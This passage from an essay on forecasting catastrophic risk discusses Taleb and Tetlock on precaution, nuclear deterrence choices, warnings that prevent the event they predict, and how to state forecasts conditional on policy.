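Those figures partly support Taleb, because the superforecasters' skill makes little difference to someone determined to miss almost nothing. But an alarm that goes off 90% of the time doesn't help anyone decide where to spend money. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people can invent a catastrophe story about almost anything, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator. Taleb accepts that some claims are frivolous, and deciding which ones requires a judgement of probability, even if nobody writes it down.

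Nuclear policy has a further problem, because governments with opposite policies can both claim to be guarding against ruin. One government builds more weapons to deter an attack, and another gives some up to make an accident less likely. The aim of avoiding ruin doesn't settle which is right, so they have to judge which choice makes nuclear war less probable.

### Warnings that work

If a warning helps prevent an event, the person who gave it can look foolish. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American fears of Russian nuclear use in autumn 2022 apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. Blinken also said the United States had reason to believe that China had told Russia, "Don't go there". Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but we can't tell from that alone whether the warnings worked.

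Forecasters can partly protect themselves from accusations of false alarm by saying in advance what they expect under each policy. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance of nuclear use if nobody acts and 5% if the president warns Moscow. If the president gives the warning and no nuclear weapon is used, critics can score only the 5% forecast, which did well. They can't fairly call the 20% forecast a false alarm, because it applied only if nobody acted.

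The opposite and more dangerous mistake is to treat a low forecast as a reason to cut the precautions it depends on. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined that astronomers would spot any large asteroid in time and that governments would certainly deflect it. The chance of extinction by asteroid would then be close to zero, and a careless official might conclude that there was no need to pay for deflection, even though the forecast was low only because forecasters assumed someone would pay for it. A report on nuclear risk should likewise say which precautions, such as working hotlines, the forecasters assumed would be in place.
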